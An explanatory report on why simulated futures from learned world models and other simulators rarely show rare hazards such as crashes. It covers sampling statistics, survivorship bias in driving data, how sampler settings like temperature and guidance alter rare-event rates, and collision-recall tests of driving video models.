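# Why simulated futures leave out rare hazards, and what they can show about tail risk

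## What is a sampled future, and how often would a rare event appear in one?

A world model learns from data to predict how a scene will develop, given the observations so far and the actions to come. Engineers train world models on driving logs, robot trials or video, then use them to generate possible futures. A rollout is one simulated future, whether from a world model or any other simulator. Developers of self-driving cars and robots use rollouts, among other things, to look for possible collisions, spills and injuries before they happen. Such events are rare in the recorded data, and a rare event seldom appears in a small sample. A handful of rollouts of a dangerous action will therefore very often be uneventful, as one would expect for a safe action.

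### How a world model produces a rollout

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety literature, define a world model by its function. The model condenses the history of observations and past actions into an internal state. From that state and the next action it computes a probability distribution over what comes next: the next state, the next observation and, where the application needs them, a reward, a safety cost or a marker for some event. In shorthand, the model is a conditional distribution

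p(future | observations so far, planned actions),

where the bar means "given". The condition on actions matters, since braking and accelerating from the same camera image lead to two different distributions.

There are far too many possible futures to inspect such a distribution directly, but a simulator can sample from it. To produce one rollout, the simulator samples a next state, feeds it back in with the next planned action, and repeats until it reaches the end of the chosen horizon, say ten seconds. A second run from the same starting point, with fresh random numbers, will usually differ. For example, a pedestrian who waited at the kerb in the first run may step out in the second. Some world models are deterministic and return the same future every time, so a hazard appears in every run or in none, and repeating the run adds no information about the hazard's probability.

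Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways systems use these predictions. In planning, a search procedure compares candidate action sequences by the futures the model predicts for each. In learning from imagination, generated trajectories train a policy, the rule by which a system picks its actions; the finished policy may run without the model and still carry the model's biases. In evaluation, engineers use the model in place of the real world to test a policy or rank several. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes an example of learning from imagination called Think2Drive, whose planner practises driving in many parallel "dream" rollouts inside a compact learned representation.

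People also watch rollouts. If a model generates video, an operator can see the outcome a robot's software predicts before approving the motion. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage, but they caution that a convincing video can still show incorrect physics. Some world models produce no images. MuZero, for example, plans by tree search and predicts only the quantities it needs to choose a move.

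### The average, the most probable and the typical future

People may use "the predicted future" to mean the average future, the single most probable one, or a typical one. A biased coin shows how much these differ. Suppose the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and someone flips it 100 times, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

The average future is the mean at each position, a row of one hundred 0.9s, which no sequence of coin flips can produce. The same problem occurs in traffic. If the car ahead is equally likely to swerve left or right, the average prediction is that it will go straight, even though it may be certain not to.

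The most probable single future is one hundred heads. The online notes *Typical Sets* explain why, using a coin that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Success is the most likely result of every flip and the flips are independent, so an unbroken run of successes is the most likely sequence. With the 90 per cent coin, one hundred heads is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails, but its probability is still only 0.9^100, or roughly 1 in 38,000.

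A typical future has about ten tails. Only one sequence has no tails, while some 17 trillion have exactly ten, so a future with ten tails is more likely even though each of those sequences is less probable. For the same values, MacKay's (2003) textbook on information theory gives the number of rarer outcomes, here tails, as 10 plus or minus 3. The number lies between 4 and 16 in about 97 per cent of trials. The typical set, the region in which nearly all samples from a distribution fall, excludes the most probable sequence in this example, which is the one with no tails.

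Rollouts are samples, so they nearly always show typical futures. If the hazard is five tails in a row, the probability that such a run occurs somewhere in 100 flips is a little below 1 in 1,000. The average future doesn't show the run, the most probable future contains no tails at all, and a typical future has its tails scattered. A sequence with the fatal run can still belong to the typical set, because membership depends on the number of tails and not on their order. A dangerous future may therefore consist of ordinary events in an unlucky order. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) gives a similar example from driving. A car's vision system may do no harm if it misclassifies an object in one frame, but a string of such errors, which is much rarer, can end in a crash.

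### Real rate, model rate and the missing hazard

In this report, a hazard is a specified harmful event with a stated rule for judging whether it occurred. An example is "the ego vehicle touches another road user within ten seconds", where the ego vehicle is the one whose actions the simulator is testing. For a given situation and action, the real rate is the probability of the hazard in the real world, and the model rate is the probability that the world model assigns to it. A clean rollout is one in which the hazard does not occur.

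Rollouts are draws from the model, and counting hazards in them measures the model rate. What the count reveals about the real rate depends on how well the two agree. A hazard that does happen in the world can therefore be absent from a set of rollouts for three reasons:

- The set is too small. The model rate is right, but nobody has drawn enough rollouts for the hazard to turn up.
- The model rate is lower than the real rate. The hazard will appear eventually, though less often than it should.
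- The hazard lies outside the model's support, meaning the set of outcomes to which the model gives any probability at all. A simulator with no means of representing liquids will not show a spill in a million runs.

Someone who sees only rollouts without the hazard cannot tell which of the three explanations applies. Drawing more rollouts fixes the problem only if the sample is too small. Learned models tend to set the rate of rare hazards too low for reasons that lie in their training data and training methods. The sampling problem comes first because it would remain even if engineers solved everything else.

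### Counting with a perfect model

Assume, then, a perfect world model, whose model rate equals the real rate for every hazard. Call this common rate p, and draw N rollouts independently from the same starting situation with the same actions. Each is clean with probability 1 − p, so all of them are clean with probability

(1 − p)^N.

If a hazard occurs in 1 in 1,000 rollouts, the chance that none of 100 rollouts will include it is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. It takes 693 rollouts to have an even chance of seeing the hazard at least once. Even with 1,000 rollouts, which would include one case on average, the chance of seeing none is 37 per cent.

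The same formula, read backwards, limits what a clean set can rule out. Choose the rate at which N clean rollouts would be a 5 per cent fluke:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, and hence N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/N. This is the rule of three: after N trials without an event, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/N. One hundred rollouts without a hazard are therefore compatible with a hazard rate of up to 3 per cent. The approximation is accurate only for more than about 30 trials. An operator would perhaps look at no more than ten rollouts before approving a robot's motion, and if none of the ten shows a hazard, the exact bound is 26 per cent.

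Medicine has used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read of operations with a complication rate of zero, or who have not yet had a disastrous complication themselves. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, also considers how thorough the methods for detecting the event were, which the formula leaves out. Thoroughness matters for rollouts too. If the rule for judging a collision or the person watching misses a glancing contact, the count of clean rollouts is too high and the bound is too low.

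The bound, 3/N, is also easy to mistake for a likely value of the hazard rate. The "95 per cent confidence" describes how the procedure performs over many repetitions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that reporting the upper bound to be conservative can backfire when the number is used in a further calculation or a decision. For example, a planner that used 3/N as its estimate would rate an action as more dangerous merely because it had simulated that action less often. The paper instead proposes a Bayesian approach, in which one states what one knows about the rate beforehand as a prior distribution, then uses the whole distribution that results after the data.

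The same paper acknowledges a difficulty with that advice, which is that priors meant to express ignorance can disagree. After 100 clean rollouts, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives a mean estimate of about 1 per cent, and another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives half that. With so little data, the estimate depends on the choice of prior, and it seems better to state that choice than to hide it behind a bound.

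Estimating the hazard's rate, p, takes far more rollouts than bounding it. The number of hazards in N rollouts has mean Np and, when p is small, a standard deviation of about √(Np). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative error of the estimated rate, about 1/√(Np). Reducing that error to 10 per cent takes about 100 observed hazards, and so about 100/p rollouts. For a hazard with a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 100,000 rollouts.

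### The same arithmetic on the road

The best-known application of these formulas is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on how many miles real autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Its benchmark was the 2013 death rate from human driving in the United States, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles (32,719 deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles).

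If F is the failure rate per mile, then R = 1 − F is the probability of getting through a mile without failure, and n clean miles support the claim that the vehicle is at least this reliable with confidence C = 1 − R^n. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With C = 0.95 and F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the numerator is −2.996 and the denominator is almost exactly −1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The quotient is 275 million miles. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate, gives the same result. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far, and would have to do so without a death.

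This is the most favourable case. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the fatality rate to within 20 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, requires observing (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. This roughly matches the hundred events given by the previous formula, since a relative standard error of 10 per cent corresponds to a margin of about 20 per cent either way. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles. At the time of the report, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

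More frequent events require far fewer test miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Showing that a fleet's rates are no higher takes 3.9 million miles without an injury and 1.6 million without a crash. We can therefore learn something about crashes from test driving, but very little about deaths. The human benchmarks are also uncertain, because many crashes go unreported and human driving changes from year to year. Kalra and Paddock note that fully accounting for this uncertainty would require still more miles.

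They concluded that developers could not show their vehicles were safe through test driving alone, and named simulation among the alternatives. A simulator replaces road miles with computation, but an analyst must still see just as many hazards before the estimate becomes stable.

### What a person could watch

A viewer who watches ten-second rollouts at normal speed, eight hours a day without a break, sees 2,880 of them per day. If none of a day's rollouts shows the hazard, and the model is perfect, the rule of three puts the hazard rate below about 1 in 1,000 rollouts. The table extends the calculation to other rates, assuming a working year of 230 days.

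| Hazard rate per rollout | Chance that 100 rollouts are all clean | Clean rollouts needed to bound the rate at this level | Rollouts needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 300 (50 minutes) | 10,000 (3.5 days) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 3,000 (1 day) | 100,000 (35 days) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 30,000 (10 days) | 1 million (1.5 years) |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 3 million (4.5 years) | 100 million (150 years) |

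Ordinary driving lies below the last row. At 25 miles per hour, a ten-second rollout covers about 120 yards. At the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used, a reported crash would occur in roughly one such rollout in 7.6 million, and a death in one in 1.3 billion. Watching the 275 million clean miles would take about 1,250 years of continuous viewing. Showing nine clips at once, at four times normal speed, would reduce this to about 35 years, but viewers might then miss a brief contact.

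These rates are averages over all driving, so they overstate the danger on an empty motorway and understate it when a child is beside a parked van. The real rate in a particular situation can be thousands of times the average, which gives a viewer some chance of finding the hazard by looking at rollouts. Even so, a rate of 1 in 1,000 is very high for a manoeuvre that a car makes every day, and a viewer would need to watch a full day of rollouts without seeing the hazard to rule that rate out. Software that checks each rollout against the hazard rule removes the limit of human attention, but generating the rollouts still takes computing time. Some statistical methods can also estimate small probabilities from far fewer rollouts by changing which futures get sampled.

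### The curse of rarity

The scarcity of rare events affects how a model is built as well as how it is used. Liu and Feng use the term "curse of rarity" to describe how safety-critical events are so infrequent, in a space with so many variables, that most available data contain very little information about them. They consider the popular phrase "long-tail challenge" imprecise, and argue that the rarity of the events matters more than the exact shape of the distribution.

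Liu and Feng's argument about training concerns noise in the gradient estimate. At each step, the training algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes for each one the direction in which a small change in the network's parameters would improve the objective, and averages these directions to estimate the gradient. It then moves the parameters accordingly. Suppose that only a small share of the examples, the safety-critical ones, contributes to the true gradient, while the contributions of the ordinary examples cancel out on average. In any actual batch they do not cancel exactly, which adds noise to the estimate. Liu and Feng prove that, under a further assumption, the variance of the usual estimate is at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate that uses only the critical examples, where ρ is the critical share. If one example in a million is critical, batches would have to be at least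 a million times larger to bring the noise down to the same level.

Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in the rarity of the events, which is correct because they define rarity on a logarithmic scale, as the number of powers of ten in 1/ρ. The variance is inversely proportional to the share itself, as is the required number of rollouts.

The theorem makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether the example is critical, which Liu and Feng consider approximately true at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. The second is that the network learns nothing, on average, from ordinary examples. This suits their main application, in which a network learns to control other cars so as to provoke dangerous encounters. It fits a world model less well, because a network that must predict all recorded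 traffic learns a great deal from uneventful scenes. For a world model, the theorem is relevant to the part of the training signal that concerns hazards. The difficulty there is clear even without the theorem, because when one clip in a million contains a collision, 99.9 per cent of batches of 1,000 clips contain none.

According to Liu and Feng, existing methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, but safety-critical perception tasks in driving often exceed a million to 1. Their 2022 preprint under the same title argues that the critical data must include near misses as well as crashes, because a network needs both outcomes to learn what separates them. Much of a crash recording is useless for this purpose, since nothing dangerous happens until the last few seconds.

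The preprint also explains why small errors matter so much for rare events. A car will drive too cautiously if its prediction system overestimates the probability of dangerous behaviour by other road users, and will be unprepared for that behaviour if the system underestimates it. If the true probability is one in a million, an absolute error of one in 100,000 does not show up in any overall measure of accuracy, yet it can make the estimate eleven times the true value. An underestimate of just one in a million can reduce the estimate to zero.

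Liu and Feng observe that as a system gets safer, it has fewer safety-critical events, which leaves fewer examples to learn from when improving it further. The rule of three applies to training sets as well as to sets of rollouts. A log of one million clips with no instance of a hazard is consistent with a real rate of zero and with a rate of three in a million. A world model fitted to that log must assign the hazard some probability, but the log alone cannot determine what that probability should be.

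## Why do learned models make rare hazards rarer than they are?

When a log contains too few crashes to estimate their probability reliably, how often a learned model generates them depends on how engineers collect the data, train the network and sample from it. Most of these choices tend to lower this rate, though some can raise it. The evidence is uneven and includes theorems about simplified models, measurements on image generators and financial simulators, and some plausible conjecture about video.

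### Recorded dangers mostly end well

Standard driving datasets such as nuScenes and OpenDV consist almost entirely of driving without collisions, according to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a preprint from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Nobody can stage crashes in large numbers at an acceptable risk, and when a risky encounter does get into a log, the human driver usually avoids a crash. A world model therefore learns how dangerous situations unfold from examples that ended safely, which the preprint calls survivorship bias.

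This bias has two parts. The first is simply that crashes are missing. Suppose that a certain kind of conflict ends in a crash with probability p, and that a crash is only k times as likely as a safe ending to enter the dataset. Crashes then make up a share

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

of the recorded conflicts. If p is 1 per cent and k is 0.1, the share is about 1 in 1,000. A model that fits this dataset perfectly has a model rate ten times too low, and testing it on held-out clips from the same dataset will not reveal the error.

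The second part of the explanation is that when a pedestrian steps out, the drivers in the logs almost always brake. A model that predicts a safe ending is right about those drivers. But a planner may need to predict what happens if the car carries on. The logs contain almost no examples of this, so the network has to extrapolate, and it may reproduce the usual safe ending. The preprint's experiments fit this explanation. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, were given scenes from just before real crashes, along with the path the car actually drove. They seldom showed the crash, most often because the simulated car deviated from the prescribed path, for example by slowing down or stopping.

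The effect has been measured, but its cause is harder to isolate. The preprint's own model, trained on routine driving and real accident videos, showed most of the crashes, but it also had a new training objective that gave extra weight to the parts of the image occupied by other road users. Without that weighting, background and general appearance dominate the objective, because a pedestrian fills only a small part of the frame. The preprint tests the weighting separately, but that test measures only how closely generated road users follow a prescribed motion, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement in predicting crashes came from the data. It would be surprising if the accident videos contributed little.

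Before balancing, about 40 per cent of the clips in the new training set showed crashes, far above any real frequency. This may do no harm when the scene makes the outcome clear, but the model could now show too many crashes when the outcome is uncertain.

### What a diffusion model learns about frequency

Many video world models, including Vista, are diffusion models. In training, the computer takes a recorded clip x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

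x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε.

The number α_t falls from 1 (a clean clip) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network takes the mixture as input and predicts the noise. To generate a new clip, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, often over several dozen steps.

The best possible prediction of the noise equals −√(1 − α_t) times the score, ∇ log p_t(x), which points in the direction where the log probability density of the noisy data rises fastest. Learning to predict noise therefore amounts to learning the score, a procedure called score matching.

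Score matching has two weaknesses with rare events. The training error is an average over examples, so a region that holds one example in a million contributes about a millionth of it. The network can be badly wrong there at almost no cost. The other weakness comes from the logarithm. Suppose that the possible futures form two well-separated groups, safe ones and crashes, and that crashes have a share h. Near the crash group the density is approximately h · p_crash(x), and so

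∇ log [h · p_crash(x)] = ∇ log h + ∇ log p_crash(x) = ∇ log p_crash(x).

Within each group, the share h drops out of the score because it is a constant, so the score is the same whether crashes make up half of all futures or a thousandth. The share affects the score only in the region between the groups, where there are few or no training examples.

*Diffusion-based Annealed Boltzmann Generators* (2026) calls this "mode blindness" and reports that it affects several related training objectives when researchers use them to estimate log-densities. The problem would be severe if a diffusion model learned only the score of clean data, but it learns the score at every noise level. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this helps because noise spreads the groups until they overlap. At those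 noise levels, many training examples fall where the score depends on h, so the network can learn the share.

Dennehy and colleagues express this as a bound. If ĥ is the share in the generated samples, then

(ĥ − h)² ≤ (squared score error) / L,

where the score error is averaged over noise levels and L measures how strongly the scores respond to a change in the share. They prove that L cannot be too small for a mixture of two round Gaussian groups, in any number of dimensions. When the groups are nine standard deviations apart, the squared error in the share is at most about three times the squared score error.

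Dennehy and colleagues also tested a trained model on compressed images of handwritten ones and eights, 40 per cent of which were ones. The generated samples reproduced this share with a relative error of 1 per cent. The researchers then altered the noise schedule, which sets how quickly the model removes noise, to make L ten times smaller. The relative error rose to 31 per cent, but the images looked as good as before. Fast samplers, which save computation by taking fewer and coarser steps, may also change how often an outcome occurs without making the samples look any worse.

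The bound is less reassuring for a rare hazard, because it limits the absolute error in a group's share. A squared score error of 0.0001 allows the share to be wrong by about 0.017. That hardly matters for a group with a share of 40 per cent, but if a hazard's real rate is 1 in 1,000, the model's rate could be anywhere from zero to 18 times that. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, since L is smallest when the two groups are equal and larger when one is rare. Even so, the experiments on digits and Gaussian mixtures used shares of 40 and 60 per cent, which are far larger than one crash in a million clips.

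Learned models can also make rare events too likely. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) finds that diffusion and flow models can do this for events that lie between two common groups. A flow model smoothly transforms a single connected cloud of noise, so it cannot split the cloud in two, and a little probability remains between the groups. In traffic, the two common futures might be a pedestrian crossing well before the car arrives and one crossing after it has passed. Some of the futures in between are collisions, so a model with this fault would predict too many collisions.

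Direct measurements of the score are also mixed. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared learned scores with exact ones on artificial two-dimensional data. For a mixture with sharply elongated groups, a standard denoising network did badly in the low-density tails, while networks trained with explicit score-matching objectives had much smaller errors there. In another case, the errors stayed low even in sparse regions. Learned scores often seem to be poor where data are scarce, but this depends on the shape of the data and the training method.

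### Smooth maps and light tails

Another possible cause is the shape of the function that the network computes. If a sampler adds no fresh noise along the way, it turns one draw of Gaussian noise, Z, into one future. Take some quantity f(Z) measured in that future, such as the peak force on a robot's arm. The function f is Lipschitz with constant L (a different L from the one above) if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L · d. For any such function, a classical theorem of probability gives

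P( f(Z) − mean ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −t² / 2L² ).

If the generator's Lipschitz constant L is 1, the probability of a value at least 5 above the mean is below 4 in a million, and the probability of one at least 10 above is below 2 in 10²². With a heavy tail, the probability falls only as a power of the distance t above the mean. If it falls with the cube of t, going from 5 to 10 makes the event only eight times rarer. A Lipschitz generator fed with Gaussian noise cannot keep matching such a tail as t grows, however much data its developers collect.

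Heavy-tailed diffusion models replace the Gaussian noise with noise from a distribution such as Student's t, which has a power-law tail, so that a smooth map of the noise can have one too. Extremes are still hard to learn, however. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (Zhao, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites recent theory in which the accuracy of score estimation depends on how heavy the data's tail is.

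The theorem is proved, but its relevance to collisions is doubtful. It limits how often a measured quantity takes extreme values, and a collision need not involve any extreme value. A car being a metre further to the left may be enough, and a smooth map can give that outcome any probability. The constant L can also be very large. A long rollout applies the network repeatedly, and if each step can stretch differences by a factor of 1.2, fifty steps can stretch them by a factor of about 9,100. The bound then rules out almost nothing of interest. Light tails are a more plausible explanation for missing extremes of wind speed or impact force than for missing crashes.

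### Temperature

Developers often adjust the sampler to make its output look better, and this can change the model rate even if training went perfectly. The simplest adjustment is temperature, which applies to models that generate a future one token (a coded piece of an image or a movement) at a time. The sampler raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 favour the options that were already likely.

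Sampling at temperature T = 0.5 squares the odds, so odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 9,801. A hazard that would occur in 1 per cent of rollouts occurs in about 0.01 per cent instead. The chance of seeing it at least once in 100 rollouts falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

The loss is greater when a hazard requires several unlikely choices in a row. Suppose it requires three, each with a probability of 10 per cent and only one alternative. The probability of all three is 1 in 1,000. Sampling at a temperature of T = 0.5 reduces the probability of each choice to 1 in 82, and of all three to about 1 in 550,000. How much this matters in practice depends on the temperature developers use.

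### Classifier-free guidance

Diffusion models have no equally simple control. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, note that scaling the scores or reducing the noise during sampling produces blurry images. They introduced a different method, which has since become standard. During training, the computer sometimes hides the condition c, so that one network learns to predict noise both with the condition and without it. In a world model, c might be the current camera image and the planned path. At each sampling step the two predictions are combined:

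ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(x_t, c) − w · ε(x_t).

With w = 0 this is ordinary sampling. A positive w exaggerates whatever difference the condition makes.

The idea behind the formula is to sample from a distribution proportional to

p(x | c)^(1+w) / p(x)^w.

If the unconditional probability p(x) is about the same for every outcome, then w = 1 squares the odds, just as a temperature of 0.5 does. Otherwise the result can be very different. Suppose a crash has a probability of 1 per cent in the present scene and 1 in 10,000 in general. With w = 1, the formula gives the crash a weight of 0.01² / 0.0001 = 1 and the safe outcome a weight of 0.99² / 0.9999 ≈ 0.98, so a crash becomes about as likely as not. Exaggerating the condition could therefore make hazards more frequent in an unusually dangerous scene.

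However, guidance does not sample exactly from this distribution. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) explains that guidance combines noisy versions of the two distributions at each step, which differs from adding noise to the combined distribution. Two standard samplers give different results at the same guidance strength, and neither gives the intended distribution. An analyst therefore cannot use the formula to correct a count of hazards in samples generated with guidance.

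Pfrommer and colleagues obtain an exact answer for a simplified case. They write γ for 1 + w, so γ = 1 means no guidance. The conditional distribution in their model consists of several Gaussian groups, all equally far from a common centre, and the unconditional distribution is a single Gaussian at that centre. They chose this form because models without a condition tend to produce cruder images. The guided density is then the product of two factors. One is the original mixture with its groups pushed outwards and widened. The other is proportional to

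exp( −((γ − 1) / 2γ) · ‖z(x)‖² ),

where z(x) is the starting noise that leads to the sample x, measured in standard deviations. This factor is largest when the starting noise is zero. Guidance thus exaggerates the features of each group and also concentrates samples around the one that grows out of zero noise. The coefficient (γ − 1)/2γ never exceeds one half, and Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the concentration is limited however strong the guidance.

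They checked the prediction on large image generators, using prompts whose images split about evenly between two kinds, such as a subject facing left or right. As a practical substitute for zero noise, they removed the coarse structure from the starting noise and saw which kind of image appeared. Stronger guidance made that kind more common, though some images of the other kind remained even at high strengths. An even split between still images is very different from a rare crash in a video. If the result carries over, guidance should make a crash rarer, but not impossible, in scenes where the zero-noise rollout is uneventful, which is probably most scenes.

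The loss of diversity is well measured for images, usually by recall, which is roughly the share of real images that have a close counterpart among the generated ones. Tang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance*, list a recall of 0.67 for the image model DiT-XL/2 without guidance and 0.57 with it. With guidance, precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose from 0.67 to 0.83. Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2023), in *CADS*, measured a recall of only 0.32 for the same model at a higher guidance strength. They also measured a recall of 0.02 for a model of clothed people trained on about 10,000 images, and they report that models trained on small datasets produce little variety even under weak guidance. Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*,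 report that classifier guidance, an older method that relies on a separate image classifier, similarly underrepresents rare samples.

The comparison in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* suggests that strong guidance does not necessarily suppress collisions in driving video. Vista ran at a guidance strength of 2.5 in the notation of Pfrommer and colleagues. The retrained model, which showed far more of the crashes, used a strength that rose from 1 in the first frame to 9 in the last. Its guidance pushed its output away from that of a general video model that had no accident training and did not receive the planned path, so it may have exaggerated what the retrained model had learned from the accident videos. The preprint does not vary the guidance strength for either model, so its effect on the number of crashes is unknown.

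### A tail that moves during training

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the network's parameters. Developers usually keep one of the last and discard the rest. Late checkpoints may simulate ordinary futures almost equally well but differ on rare ones. One may leave out the tail, while another may produce extremes that never occur in reality. Zhao and colleagues attribute these differences to the weak training signal in the tail, where random noise from the last few updates can determine the model's behavior.

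One study tested simulators of financial returns, where the rare event is a large loss. It used 1,000 price paths from each simulator to estimate the loss threshold for the worst 5 per cent of outcomes and the average loss beyond it. On artificial data with known answers, a diffusion model's single best checkpoint had an average relative error of 7.7 per cent. Drawing the same total of 1,000 paths from 20 checkpoints reduced this to 3.7 per cent. A perfect model would have had an error of 3.1 per cent from sampling alone. On stock-market data, pooling paths from several checkpoints cut the error from 22 per cent to about 11 per cent.

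Their theory splits the expected squared error of the loss threshold into three parts. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

(b² + σ² / K) / f² + sampling error,

where b is the bias that all checkpoints share, σ² is the variance between checkpoints, K is the effective number of independent checkpoints, and f is the true probability density at the threshold. Pooling raises K and so reduces the middle term, but it leaves b untouched. It helped the diffusion model a great deal because that model's errors varied almost independently between checkpoints. It hardly helped two simulators of another type, generative adversarial networks. In one of these the checkpoints mostly erred in the same direction, and in the other their errors were too closely correlated for pooling to add much.

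This kind of instability need not lower the average rate at which models generate a hazard, but it can still lead to too many rollouts without the hazard. Suppose nine checkpoints in ten give a hazard zero probability and the tenth gives it ten times the real rate. The average is correct, but a developer who picks one checkpoint has a 90 per cent chance of getting a model that never shows the hazard. It is a conjecture that video models behave this way. The financial tests covered tails of 1 to 10 per cent, where even 1,000 paths contain about ten or more relevant cases.

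### What more rollouts can cure

More rollouts reduce only the sampling error, so they cannot correct a model rate that is too low. If the hazard with a real rate of 1 per cent is sampled at a temperature of 0.5, there is a 97 per cent chance that it will not appear in the first 300 rollouts. By the rule of three, an analyst would then put the rate below 1 per cent. If the hazard appeared once in 10,000 rollouts, the upper bound would be about 5 in 10,000, or one twentieth of the real rate, so the extra rollouts would have made the analyst more confident of a wrong answer.

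A larger sample helps someone who only needs to find an example of the hazard, as long as the model gives the hazard a nonzero probability. If the hazard occurs in the model at a tenth of its real rate, finding an example takes about ten times as many rollouts as it would at the real rate.

The sampling settings are the easiest to correct. An engineer can repeat the rollouts at a temperature of 1 and without guidance, accept some loss of image quality, and compare the counts to see how much the settings mattered. If checkpoints differ, the engineer can spread the same number of rollouts over several of them. Correcting errors in the score or in the shape of the tail requires a different noise schedule, a different type of noise, or retraining. If the crashes are missing from the data, the model's samples can't show how many there should have been, so that information has to come from outside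 the log, for instance from accident footage, injury statistics or physical tests.

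## What do learned simulators show when a rare event is due?

Accident footage can be used to test a world model as well as train it. If a dashcam recording ends in a crash, an engineer can start the model from a frame shortly before the impact and check whether the rollout also ends in a crash. The model's collision recall is the share of these scenes for which the rollout shows a crash. This test largely avoids the sampling problem, because a crash is no longer a rare outcome when it is half a second away. If most rollouts still omit the crash, chance is unlikely to be the reason.

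### One hundred scenes before a crash

In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, the Wisconsin researchers ran this test on 100 scenes from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos. Every scene ended in a collision involving the car with the camera. The researchers started each model about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the impact. The model received one camera image and the path the car actually drove, and generated 25 frames. It had no information about how other road users would move. People then labelled each generated video as a collision or no collision, in random order and without knowing which model had produced it.

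Half a second before impact, Vista's rollouts showed the collision in 9 per cent of scenes and GEM's in 12 per cent. The researchers' retrained model, which they call the neutral world model, showed it in 86 per cent. With 100 scenes, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 5 to 16 per cent for Vista, 7 to 20 for GEM and 78 to 92 for the neutral model. Vista and GEM are too close to rank, but chance cannot explain why both scored so far below the neutral model.

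Recall for Vista and GEM was higher when the simulation started closer to the impact, but it stayed low at all four starting points. The earlier starts are harder to interpret. Very little can change in the last half second before a crash, but two seconds before, the other driver may still have time to brake, so even a perfect model would show some safe endings.

Each model generated only one video per scene, so the results don't show whether more videos would reveal more crashes. A recall of 9 per cent could mean that Vista gives every one of these crashes a probability of about 9 per cent. Ten videos per scene would then reveal the crash in 61 per cent of scenes. It could also mean that Vista always shows the crash in nine scenes and never in the other 91, in which case extra videos would reveal no more crashes. Sampling repeatedly from the same scenes would distinguish these possibilities.

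### False alarms

A model could achieve perfect recall by showing a crash every time, so the researchers also used clips in which nothing happened. Vista and GEM showed a false collision in 2 per cent of 50 uneventful clips from MM-AU, and the neutral model did so in 8 per cent. No model showed false collisions in more than 1 per cent of 100 routine driving clips from nuScenes.

The neutral model evidently does not treat all dashcam footage as the start of an accident. It showed false collisions in four of 50 clips, or 8 per cent, but with so few clips the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 19 per cent. Even a low false collision rate matters when real crashes are rare. If one scene in 1,000 leads to a crash and the model shows a collision in 86 per cent of those scenes, a false collision rate of 1 per cent would mean that about 8 per cent of the collisions it shows are real. With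 a false collision rate of 8 per cent, only about 1 per cent of them would be real.

The test also lacks near misses. The uneventful clips for MM-AU come from the earliest part of the accident videos, before anything abnormal happens. A model that showed a crash whenever another vehicle was close and getting closer would do well on both these clips and the accident scenes. Testing whether the neutral model can tell a crash from a near miss would require scenes that look just as dangerous but ended safely.

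### How the collisions disappeared

For the rollouts that began half a second before impact and showed no collision, the labellers recorded how the crash had gone missing. They used four categories:

- The ego vehicle left its prescribed path.
- The other road user changed speed or direction.
- The other road user faded out of the scene.
- The gap stopped closing, because both vehicles moved at the same speed or the whole scene froze.

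The first was the most common for both Vista and GEM. Together with the last, it accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes. In one example, a van crossed in front of the car and the two collided. In Vista's rollout the van vanished, while in GEM's the car stopped. In another, the car ran into the vehicle ahead. In Vista's rollout the two kept moving in step, and in GEM's the vehicle ahead accelerated away.

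Some of these errors are easier to detect than others. Software can compare the motion in the video with the prescribed path, and an attentive viewer may notice a van dissolving. A lead car that keeps its distance is harder to detect because it looks like ordinary traffic. When the ego vehicle leaves its path, the rollout may accurately predict the result of a different action than the engineer asked about.

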